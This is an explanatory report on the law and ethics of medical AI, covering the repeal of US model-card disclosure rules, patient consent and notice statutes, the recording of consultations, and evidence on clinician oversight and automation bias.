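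A hospital could have searched its tools as the rule requires and still missed the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not one of the program's inputs. The general ban would still apply, but somebody would first have to notice the program's unequal effect. An executive order of April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases like this one, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another.

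What counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the hospital's size and on what the developer told it about the tool. The rule is therefore easier for small hospitals to meet, but it protects patients best when developers disclose a lot.

### The repeal of the US disclosure rules

Until recently, federal policy was to make some developers disclose information about their tools. Since January 2025, makers of certified record systems that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer tested it and how it will be monitored. People often call this information a model card and compare it to the nutrition label on food. Certification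 is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) completed the repeal on 26 October 2026, when it issued the final rule, known as HTI-5. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and a few provisions follow on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, the Government Accountability Office's review for Congress. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification requirements and removed only 14, but it went ahead with the repeal for model cards. Pennic (2026) explained in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display the information, keep it up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. The $1.55 billion in that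 title is ONC's estimate of the savings from the whole rule.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the work of producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the non-discrimination rule. It had written in its proposal that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" using one. Most commenters on the cards opposed the repeal, and some replied that the cards were meant mainly for the committees that choose a hospital's software, not for bedside staff.

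The California Department of Justice (2026) sent ONC the most detailed evidence from hospitals. In an inquiry that began in 2022, the department found that many hospitals had little insight into how their tools worked and relied on the vendors' own assessments that the tools were unbiased. Some had removed race from their data without checking whether this reduced bias. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

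This is good evidence that hospitals need the information, but weaker evidence that the cards supplied it. The inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory, and people can rate transparency highly without reading a label. ONC may well be right that the cards were little used, but California's answer that ONC should have improved them seems better than dropping them, especially since the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it.

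ONC's reliance on other rules is less convincing. The FDA does not review many of the tools inside record systems, and a hospital can hardly check a tool for discriminatory inputs if the developer will not say what the inputs are. The hospital can still demand the same 31 items in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with each update. But small hospitals have the least power to negotiate such terms and can least afford to test a model themselves.

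### Common rules across countries

Universality can also mean that the same legal rules apply everywhere. A company would then need to prove its product only once, and patients in small countries would not have to wait for it.

Regulators have agreed on principles but not on rules. In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and China, published ten principles of good machine learning practice. They build on a list that the American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. Under the principles, developers should, for example, keep training data separate from test data, use data that represent the intended patients, and test the product under clinically relevant conditions. The principles are not binding and contain no thresholds, so two regulators can endorse them and still reach different decisions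 about the same product.

Many countries have yet to write their own rules. The WHO's European office surveyed 50 of the region's 53 member states in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 64% already used AI to assist with diagnosis, but only four had a national strategy specifically for AI in health. Legal uncertainty was the most common obstacle, named by 86% of countries. The answers came from governments themselves, and a country can regulate AI well without a special strategy, but the survey suggests that the law lags behind the use of AI even in a fairly wealthy region.

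A country with few experts can rely on another country's approval of a device. Richer countries do this too. Great Britain accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, and Singapore and Australia take account of decisions by the FDA and other foreign regulators. This makes good sense for a product like a surgical clamp, which works in much the same way anywhere. But regulators approve an AI device based on tests with particular patients and equipment, and the patients and equipment in the country relying on that approval may be different.

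Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease had been highly accurate in the laboratory. But Beede and colleagues (2020) observed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand and reported that it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because their quality was too poor. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms that they could not darken. A patient whose photograph the program rejected might have to make an unnecessary trip to a specialist.

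Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a more encouraging example. Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) ran five commercial products on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five did better than the local radiologists, although the products were less accurate for people over 60 and for those who had previously had tuberculosis. The WHO recommended this kind of software for screening adults in 2021, but it advises countries to test the software on their own population to choose the score that counts as positive.

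Other countries could divide the work in the same way. They could trust a foreign regulator's judgement of the engineering, the cybersecurity and the company's procedures, since these don't depend on where the patients live. They could then ask the maker for one more test, on local patients. For systems that read medical images, stored scans from a few hospitals would often be enough, and the test might take only weeks. A chatbot would be harder to check this way, because it would have to work in the local languages and its advice would have to fit the drugs local pharmacies stock and the distance to the nearest hospital.

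## What patients must be told and when they must agree

A hospital that has checked an AI product on its own patients still has to decide what to tell them about it. People use "consent" for at least four different things, and a patient can have one without the others. Suppose a man sees a specialist about a painful knee. A note-taking tool records the conversation, another program examines his scan, and a third recommends surgery.

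| What people call consent | What the clinic might say | Usual source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for treatment | "Do you agree to the operation?" | Consent law, which courts developed |
| Notice that AI is used | "Software helped to examine your scan" | Disclosure statutes and data protection law |
| Permission to record or to use data | "May we record this conversation?" | Recording, privacy and data protection laws |
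| A right to refuse AI or ask for a human | "Would you rather we did this without the software?" | Seldom any law, sometimes hospital policy |

The man could sign a valid consent form for the operation without knowing that any software was involved. He could also agree to the recording and have no say over the program that examined his scan.

Permission to use data causes the most confusion. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, providing care is usually a sufficient reason for a hospital to process a patient's records without asking. Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) explains that the National Health Service (NHS) must tell patients clearly if AI processes their personal data, but can usually do so through a privacy notice such as a web page. The NHS does not have to let patients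 opt out of AI in their own care. England's National Data Opt-Out covers only research and planning.

### The legal test

The leading American case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A surgeon operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning the roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and the patient became paralysed. A federal appeals court ruled that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding about the treatment. Courts had previously judged disclosure by what doctors customarily tell patients, and courts in roughly half of US states still do.

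The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her obstetrician did not tell her of a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must discuss reasonable alternatives and any risk that a reasonable patient would consider significant, or that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to this particular patient.

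Both tests concern a decision the patient has to make. To win compensation, a patient must normally also show that disclosure would have changed the decision and that the treatment caused an injury. A patient who learns after successful treatment that a doctor used AI has little to sue for under consent law.

Courts have had few chances to apply these tests to AI, so any answer is partly a prediction. The answer depends heavily on what the software does, as three cases show.

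**Scan-sorting tools.** Suppose a woman has a head scan, and a program moves it from tenth to second in the radiologist's queue. She agreed to the scan, and a radiologist will read it wherever the program places it. The program could harm her by putting an urgent scan last, but consent law probably does not require anyone to tell her about the program, because she had no decision to make about the queue.

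A knee specialist who follows a program's recommendation to operate must still explain the operation's risks and the alternatives. If he would have recommended surgery anyway, the program's role seems unimportant. If he favoured physiotherapy until the program disagreed, a reasonable patient might well want to know, because his initial preference shows that physiotherapy was a serious option. A patient who had told him that she did not want a computer choosing her treatment would have a stronger case under *Montgomery*, since he knew that it mattered to her.

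The case for disclosure is strongest when a chatbot speaks to the patient. A woman who believes she is talking to a nurse may trust the advice more than she otherwise would, and if she is told the truth, she can ask for a person. But judges developed consent law for operations, and it doesn't fit well with a conversation in which nobody proposes a treatment, so patients who talk to chatbots depend more on statutes.

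### How much should doctors disclose?

Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen argued in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that American doctors are unlikely to be liable for not telling patients that AI helped them form a recommendation. Doctors draw on textbooks, journals, past cases and conversations with colleagues, and courts do not expect them to list all these sources. Cohen saw no general reason in existing doctrine to treat AI differently.

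He allowed for some exceptions. A doctor might have to disclose the use of AI if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it plays an unusually large part in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than improve care. The last exception has some support in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), in which California's highest court held that a doctor should have told a patient about his own research and financial interest in the patient's cells.

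Cohen's account of the law is persuasive, but the comparison with textbooks has weakened since 2020. A textbook does not read a patient's record and name a treatment for that patient. A colleague's opinion is a closer match, although a patient can often learn from the notes that the doctor consulted a colleague.

In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) considered what hospitals ought to tell patients, whatever the law requires. They proposed that disclosure should depend on how likely the tool is to cause physical harm, given human checks, and on whether the patient could act on the information. They wanted health care organisations to make these judgements so that individual doctors would not each have to work out a policy.

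This approach would probably require little or nothing for the scan-sorting tool, because the patient cannot act on the information. It would require the chatbot to identify itself and offer a way to reach a person. The treatment recommendation falls between these two, and a hospital might reasonably require a conversation when the operation is risky and other treatments are available. A note-taking tool is less physically dangerous than the chatbot, but a patient can easily decline it, which is a good reason to ask permission.

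The proposal's weakness is that the hospital largely controls what patients can do. By offering no alternative to a tool, it could leave patients unable to act on the information and so reduce its own duty to tell them. The organisation that bought the tool must also judge its risk, often without good evidence from its own patients.

Critics of wider disclosure worry that it would frighten patients for no benefit, and that some might refuse a tool that would have helped them or distrust sound advice. The concern deserves weight, but doctors once made the same argument for concealing the risks of surgery. The court in *Canterbury* allowed doctors to withhold information that would seriously harm a patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thought necessary.

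The objection that nobody reads notices is harder to answer. Patients already sign or scroll past many forms, and a hospital that runs a hundred AI tools cannot explain each one. A line on every letter saying "we may use AI" would soon be as uninformative as a cookie banner. It could also help the hospital more than the patient, because the hospital could later argue that the patient knew AI might be used. These problems are a reason to disclose fewer things at more useful moments, as Mello and colleagues suggest.

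### Should patients be able to refuse AI?

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm made the best-known case for a right to refuse in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They gave three grounds. Doctors help patients work out what they value, and a patient may not want software to take over part of that role. AI systems can be biased in ways nobody can see. A patient may also have rational concerns about AI's long-term effects on health care and society, and not wish to contribute to them.

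Bias is the weakest of these grounds, because a hospital should not use a seriously biased tool on anyone, whether or not they object. The other two are more convincing. A patient can refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons without proving that transfusions are dangerous, and an objection to AI does not obviously need more justification.

Refusing AI differs from refusing a treatment because the hospital has to provide something else rather than just stop. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, an article about consent in the NHS, discusses the World Health Organization's view that services should not deny care to people who refuse AI. It argues that British consent law is already adequate and that the NHS may not be able to guarantee care without AI in future, just as it does not offer manual versions of other automated processes. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme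 Court held that doctors should use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable enough to offer. If responsible doctors no longer considered care without AI reasonable, a patient could not easily use *Montgomery* to demand it.

The extra work created by a right to refuse AI depends on how many patients use it. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. At that rate, a programme screening 50,000 women would need about 56,000 readings instead of 100,000. If 5% of the women refused AI and had two human readers, the programme would need about 2,200 more readings, or 4%. If 30% refused, it would need about 13,200 more, or 24%. The programme could probably handle the smaller increase, as long as it had not already cut staff to match the reduced workload.

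A woman who refused AI would also need to know that AI-supported screening found more cancers in the trial. California's highest court recognised a similar duty in *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), when it held that a doctor should explain the danger of declining a cervical smear test. A right to refuse AI therefore requires telling patients more than that AI is being used, because a refusal is informed only if the patient knows how well the software and the alternative work.

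### What the statutes require

Legislators have mostly chosen notice. The laws below differ more in what triggers the duty than in what patients hear.

| Law | Trigger | What the patient must be told | Main exemption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (in force January 2025) | A clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health | That AI generated it, and how to contact a person | Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed; scheduling and billing |
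| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment | That the practitioner uses it | No set wording or timing |
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | AI is used in relation to a health service or treatment | That the patient is interacting with AI | Notice can come later in an emergency; may not cover private providers |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 (October 2025) | AI is used in a patient's care | That AI is used | No set wording or timing |
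| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | An AI system interacts directly with people | That they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (December 2027) | A listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person | That the system is used | Leaves out most AI medical devices |
| GDPR (2018) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing | That this happens, the logic involved and the likely consequences | Decisions in which a person plays a real part |

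California requires a disclaimer on messages written by AI and specifies where it must appear. A letter or email must carry it at the beginning, an online chat must display it throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and the end. No disclaimer is required if a human provider has "read and reviewed" the message. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone check what AI writes, and a message that a doctor has carefully corrected is arguably the doctor's own.

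The law sets no standard for the review, though, and a busy doctor can approve a draft in seconds. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 20 doctors answered simulated messages using AI drafts, some with planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. The experiment was small and artificial, but it suggests that a doctor's review is a poor reason not to tell patients that AI was used. Without a label, a Californian also cannot tell whether a doctor wrote a message or approved an AI draft.

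SB 1188, one of the two Texas laws, is mainly about electronic health records, but it also applies to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis. They must review the records that AI creates, and they must still tell the patient that they used AI. A doctor who checks an AI's suggested diagnosis and then writes to the patient personally must disclose the AI in Texas but not in California.

HB 149 is a general AI law. Its main disclosure duty falls on government agencies whose AI systems interact with the public. A separate sentence requires health care providers to give "the disclosure" by the day of the first treatment, but that sentence refers back to the agencies' duty, so it is unclear whether a private hospital must comply. A cautious hospital would give the notice anyway, since doing so takes little effort.

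Italy's law applies most broadly but requires some of the least information. Patients have a right to be told that AI is used. On its face, this covers even the scan-sorting tool, which the American laws probably do not cover. The government's original bill would also have entitled patients to information about the benefits and the logic behind the decision, but the final article on health care dropped this. Another article requires professionals to tell clients in clear and simple language about the AI systems they use.

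The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only if the system is on a particular list in the Act. The list includes emergency triage, so a hospital will have to tell a patient that AI helped to decide how urgently she needed care. Most AI medical devices are high-risk for a different reason and are not on the list, so the Act will not require the hospital to tell her that AI read her mammogram.

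The GDPR comes closest to a right to a human. People can generally avoid decisions based solely on automated processing, and where the law permits such decisions they can ask for human intervention and contest the result. For decisions that use health data, the hospital needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The difficulty is the word "solely". A doctor who considers an AI's suggestion and makes the decision takes it outside the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A hospital whose staff always follow a triage score might therefore fall within the rule even though a nurse presses the button. (Some laws go further and require a clinician to make the decision.)

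### What patients want

Most people want to be told when AI is used in their health care, and many also want a choice. *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024) reports a US survey in which 63% of adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be told, and only about 5% did not want to be told at all. The survey did not establish whether people wanted to be able to refuse.

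In March 2026, Focaldata polled 2,093 UK adults online for King's College London about four possible uses of AI in the NHS: suggesting diagnoses from test results, writing up appointments, checking X-rays and deciding a patient's place in the queue. For each use, 58% to 63% thought patients should be told in advance and be able to opt out. Another 16% to 18% preferred notice without an opt-out, and a similar share thought no notice was necessary.

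The answers hardly changed from one use of AI to another. This complicates any policy that scales disclosure to risk, because the public seems to want the same choice about a note-taking tool as about one used to decide who gets treated first. However, people may have been reacting to AI in general rather than to each use. Respondents guessed that 39% of general practitioners used AI for clinical decisions, while an earlier survey of the doctors had put the figure at 8%. The poll also had no question about whether people would still want an opt-out if it meant a longer wait.

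People can want a choice about AI without wanting to settle medical disputes themselves. When the pollsters asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, 55% wanted a second doctor to review it, and only 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves.

Patients are told about AI far less often than they want to be. Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reported on a survey by the Patients Association, a British charity. In the survey, 49% of respondents believed that AI had played a part in their care, but only 10% said that anyone had clearly told them. With 243 responses, the survey is too small to give a reliable national figure, and patients may be wrong about whether AI was used. It also found that 71% thought it very important to be told, close to the 72% that the Pew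 Research Center found in the United States.

Longer discussions produced a somewhat different order of priorities. In *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public attended workshops where they could question experts and think through real examples. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, the 78 participants broadly reflected the UK population. They supported AI in health care provided it was accurate and people supervised it. They put both conditions ahead of faster adoption, and telling patients about a tool does not meet either one.

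The charity coalition National Voices held separate workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability. Participants wanted plain explanations, a person to speak to and a way to opt out where needed. Those with a learning disability linked simple consent procedures to their independence. A notice on a hospital's website would do little to inform someone who cannot easily read it, so even a rule that only requires notice has to specify who must be able to understand that notice.

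Experiments show that disclosing AI use lowers people's opinion of medical advice and of doctors. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. People found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they believed that AI had produced it, alone or with a doctor, and they were less willing to follow it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same group showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for doctors. Participants rated a doctor as less competent and less trustworthy if the advertisement mentioned AI, including AI for administrative work.

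The effect may be smaller when people judge a complete message. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found that people slightly preferred replies written by AI to those written by doctors. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and most remained satisfied.

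All three experiments used imaginary patients, and none followed what happened to trust over time. They also cannot measure the damage when a patient finds out later that nobody mentioned the AI. In the poll by King's College London, 54% of people who had seen a health professional use a chatbot in a consultation had felt comfortable, while only 24% of everyone else expected to. This may mean that experience reduces the fear, but the first group had only 171 people, and doctors may use chatbots more openly with patients who seem relaxed about them.

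### Britain's expectation to be informed

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare responded to this evidence in September 2026 by proposing what the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed". The MHRA describes it as a proportionate way to keep patients informed as AI becomes more embedded in the NHS. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said that patients want to know when AI is used, that it supports clinicians rather than replacing them, and that somebody is accountable if things go wrong.

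HTN reported that the Commission wants a "system approach" to transparency across care pathways. The health service as a whole would then be responsible for informing patients, so they would not have to rely on individual doctors remembering to do it. A proportionate approach could mean general information about the scan-sorting tool in an appointment letter, a conversation about the treatment recommendation, and a clear statement at the start of a chat.

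An expectation to be informed is a form of notice that would go further than a website privacy policy, but it would not in itself give patients the opt-out that about six in ten want. Not offering a general opt-out is defensible, since it could become expensive and some patients would be worse off for using it. But the government should then be candid that patients would be told about the use of AI in their care without gaining control over it.

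The government has accepted the recommendation along with the other 43, and MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells patients the changes could bring clearer information and stronger opportunities to raise concerns. Acceptance does not give patients a right they can enforce in court. The expectation would carry more weight if the Care Quality Commission checked that hospitals met it or the General Medical Council included it in its guidance for doctors.

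### Recording the consultation

Note-taking tools record what patients say, so recording laws can apply to them whether or not the software counts as a medical device. US federal law allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, so a doctor's own agreement can be enough. California and about a dozen other states generally require everyone's agreement. In California, a person whose confidential conversation is recorded without permission can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss.

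In November 2025 a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, over its use of Abridge, a popular note-taking tool. According to the complaint, the tool recorded his appointment that July without his knowledge, and his medical notes stated that he had been informed and had consented. He also sued on behalf of other patients, and the complaint estimated that there could be more than 100,000. At $5,000 each, that would come to $500 million. These are allegations, but if software or a template adds "the patient consented" to every note, the statement is not evidence that any particular patient agreed.

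The company that supplies the tool can also be at legal risk. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned businesses such as Verizon complained that Google's AI had listened in. A federal judge in California let the case continue because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it had done so. Other judges have required evidence of actual use. If capability is enough, a hospital's patients might need to agree to the software company listening as well as to the doctor recording, unless the contract and the software's design prevent the company from using the conversation.

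Illinois has gone further for therapy. Under an August 2025 law, a licensed therapist who records or transcribes a session and wants to use AI to help with the work must first tell the patient in writing what the AI is for and get the patient's consent. In the NHS, according to King's College London, clinicians must make sure patients know about a recording. This is notice rather than consent, although a patient who knows can object.

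Patients' willingness to consent depends heavily on what they are told. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied a note-taking pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York. Of 103 patients, 82% were willing to consent after a basic explanation, but only 55% were willing after hearing details of the AI's features, the storage of their data and the companies involved. The study was small and covered one health system, and the amount of information may itself have put some people off. Even so, the drop of 27 percentage points suggests that many patients who agree in routine care do so with incomplete information.

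When patients are asked also matters, because a patient whose doctor has already opened the app may feel awkward about refusing, especially if the doctor mentions that the tool saves time. A clinic could send a short explanation with the appointment notice and let patients decline before they arrive. The doctor would then only need to confirm the answer, and the patient would have had time to think about who else might hear the recording.

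### Consent to a system that changes

A patient may agree to the use of one version of a product and be treated with another. A maker that updates a device under a predetermined change control plan should tell users what has changed. But the user is usually a hospital, and no general rule requires the hospital to tell its patients.

Asking everyone again after each update would make little sense. If a hospital tells a woman that "AI helps to read your mammogram", the statement stays true through any number of versions because it is so general. Telling her that the software finds nine cancers in ten would be more useful, but that figure could be wrong within a year.

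The materiality test from *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* is a reasonable way to sort the changes. The hospital can ask whether a reasonable patient who accepted the old arrangement might refuse the new one.

| Change | Example | What the patient should get |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, performance as good or better | The maker retrains a mammogram reader and it passes its tests | Nothing beyond the original notice |
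| Less human involvement | AI messages go out without a doctor's review | New notice, which California's law already requires |
| New purpose | The mammogram reader also predicts cancer risk five years ahead | A new request for permission, before anyone produces the result |
| New use of data | The supplier starts to train its models on recordings | New permission if the original agreement did not cover it |

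The third example needs permission because some women would rather not know their future risk, and they cannot unlearn it once told. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collected data from a patient must tell the patient before using the data for a different purpose. If it relied on consent, that consent covers only the purposes the patient agreed to.

These distinctions work less well for generative AI. Suppose a man has spent two months talking to a therapy chatbot when the company replaces the foundation model. The new model might challenge him where the old one, in which he chose to confide, reassured him. This could happen even though the purpose, privacy policy and level of supervision stay the same and the new model may score higher on every benchmark. The company should tell him before the next session and offer him a person to speak to, because he will notice the change and may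 not know whether it is in the software or in himself.

Model updates also limit the effect of withdrawing consent. Under the GDPR, a patient who agreed to the use of recordings for training can withdraw consent at any time, but this does not make the earlier training unlawful. Deleting the recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and later versions may build on that model. A clinic that asks for this consent should explain beforehand that the patient can stop future use of the recordings but probably cannot undo training that has already taken place.

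## Human supervision and AI that acts on its own

Notice and consent rules leave patients to judge software that few of them can assess, so many laws also rely on a clinician to check its output. This protects patients only if the clinician notices the mistakes. Some developers have also begun working towards systems that make decisions nobody checks first.

### Where the law requires a person

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These duties will apply to most AI medical devices from August 2028. They do not require a doctor to check every output.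 The degree of oversight depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so a monthly review of overall results might be enough for some tools.

American states have gone further for particular decisions, especially in mental health. The table draws partly on MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* and on a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

| State | What the law restricts | What remains lawful |
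|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy | Administrative work, and recommendations that a licensed professional reviews and approves |
| Maine (2026) | Only licensed professionals may deliver therapy offered to the public | Conversation that nobody offers as therapy |
| Nebraska, Tennessee and Idaho (2026) | Chatbots may not pose as mental health professionals or professional care | Chatbots that make no such claim |
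| Utah (2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI | The chatbots themselves |

The laws in Nebraska, Tennessee and Idaho have the same weakness as a device law based on intended use, because a company can stop making the claim the law covers without changing how its chatbot talks to users. The Illinois law is harder to avoid, but it also excludes products that may work. Limbic, whose AI voice provides talking therapy in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, could be unable to offer that therapy in Illinois even if the FDA authorised it. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of legislation in all 50 states, describes bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts that would require professionals to supervise such services in real time or monitor them continuously. A therapist would then have to be on duty whenever the chatbot was in use, which would remove much of the reason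 for using a chatbot.

In California, since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may refuse or delay care as not medically necessary. Insurers can still use AI to sort or approve requests. Arizona has required a medical director to review such refusals individually since July 2026.

Device labels also assign work to clinicians. The FDA authorised OsteoDetect, the wrist-fracture software, as an aid that does not replace a clinician's own review of the X-ray. The label limits what the maker can claim, but no inspector checks how long a doctor looks at the image. The FDA has occasionally authorised software without this condition. In 2018 it allowed a program now called LumineticsCore to screen people with diabetes for eye disease and decide whether to refer them, with no specialist reading the photographs. The program makes only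 this decision, for one disease, and a specialist sees the patients it refers.

### What a reviewer needs

A doctor can sign a decision without considering the case. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A rule that required only a doctor's decision would not have prevented these refusals, since doctors signed them.

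Reviewers need enough time to reach their own view. A doctor who must approve 100 AI-drafted prescriptions in an hour has 36 seconds for each. Reviewers also need information that did not come from the software. If a chatbot never asks a patient about dizziness, a doctor who reads only its summary cannot know that the patient is dizzy.

Skill matters because a reviewer who could not have made the diagnosis alone will struggle to recognise a wrong one. Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the AI without being penalised for slowing the queue. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues warned that hospitals make agreement the easier choice when they ask doctors to justify only their disagreements.

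*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* points out that frameworks such as the AI Act call for oversight but do not specify the working conditions that let physicians keep their independent judgement. It recommends agreed triggers for checking an output, limits on what doctors delegate, and deliberate practice of skills. The AI Act's requirement of "support" could cover the reviewer's time, but the Act sets no minimum.

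### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Several experiments have given clinicians bad advice on purpose. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see AI predictions with or without an explanatory image that highlighted what the model had relied on. Some predictions came from a model with a built-in bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

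| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | Up 2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | Up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | Down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | Down 9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly change the harm from the biased model, even though some highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease. This is a problem for laws that rely on transparency to make oversight work. The clinicians completed the study online, however, and might take more care with a patient in front of them.

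Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Half received ordinary ChatGPT advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors who saw the errors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

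Experienced doctors are somewhat better at spotting wrong AI advice, but even they do much worse when the advice is wrong than when it is right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with advice that they believed came from AI. When the advice was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in only 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%. A hospital that relies on a doctor to check the AI's advice should therefore not give that job to its most junior one.

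### Does a doctor improve on the software?

Supervision improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects 5 of the 10 mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 correct answers raises the total to 93. If the doctor wrongly overrules 8, the total falls to 87, which is worse than the software alone.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues compared physicians working without GPT-4, physicians using it, and GPT-4 alone in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, with a plausible range of 2 to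 30 points.

The comparison favoured GPT-4 in that someone had already examined each patient and written down the findings that mattered, and the researchers had written careful instructions for it.

The same group found a clearer benefit when they tested decisions about treatment and follow-up instead of diagnosis. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a trial of 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial found no sign that physicians improved on the software's own answers.

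*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, across 106 experiments in many fields, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

According to Medical Economics, a JAMA essay of August 2026 used such evidence to argue that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors, putting a doctor in charge of correcting it will probably make the results worse. Two of the essay's four writers have a commercial interest in the answer, since Vinod Khosla invests in AI companies and Neal Khosla co-founded one that offers online primary care. The argument is still sound for tasks where AI is consistently better. But someone has to establish that this is true for a given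 task and the patients concerned, and most of the evidence comes from written cases.

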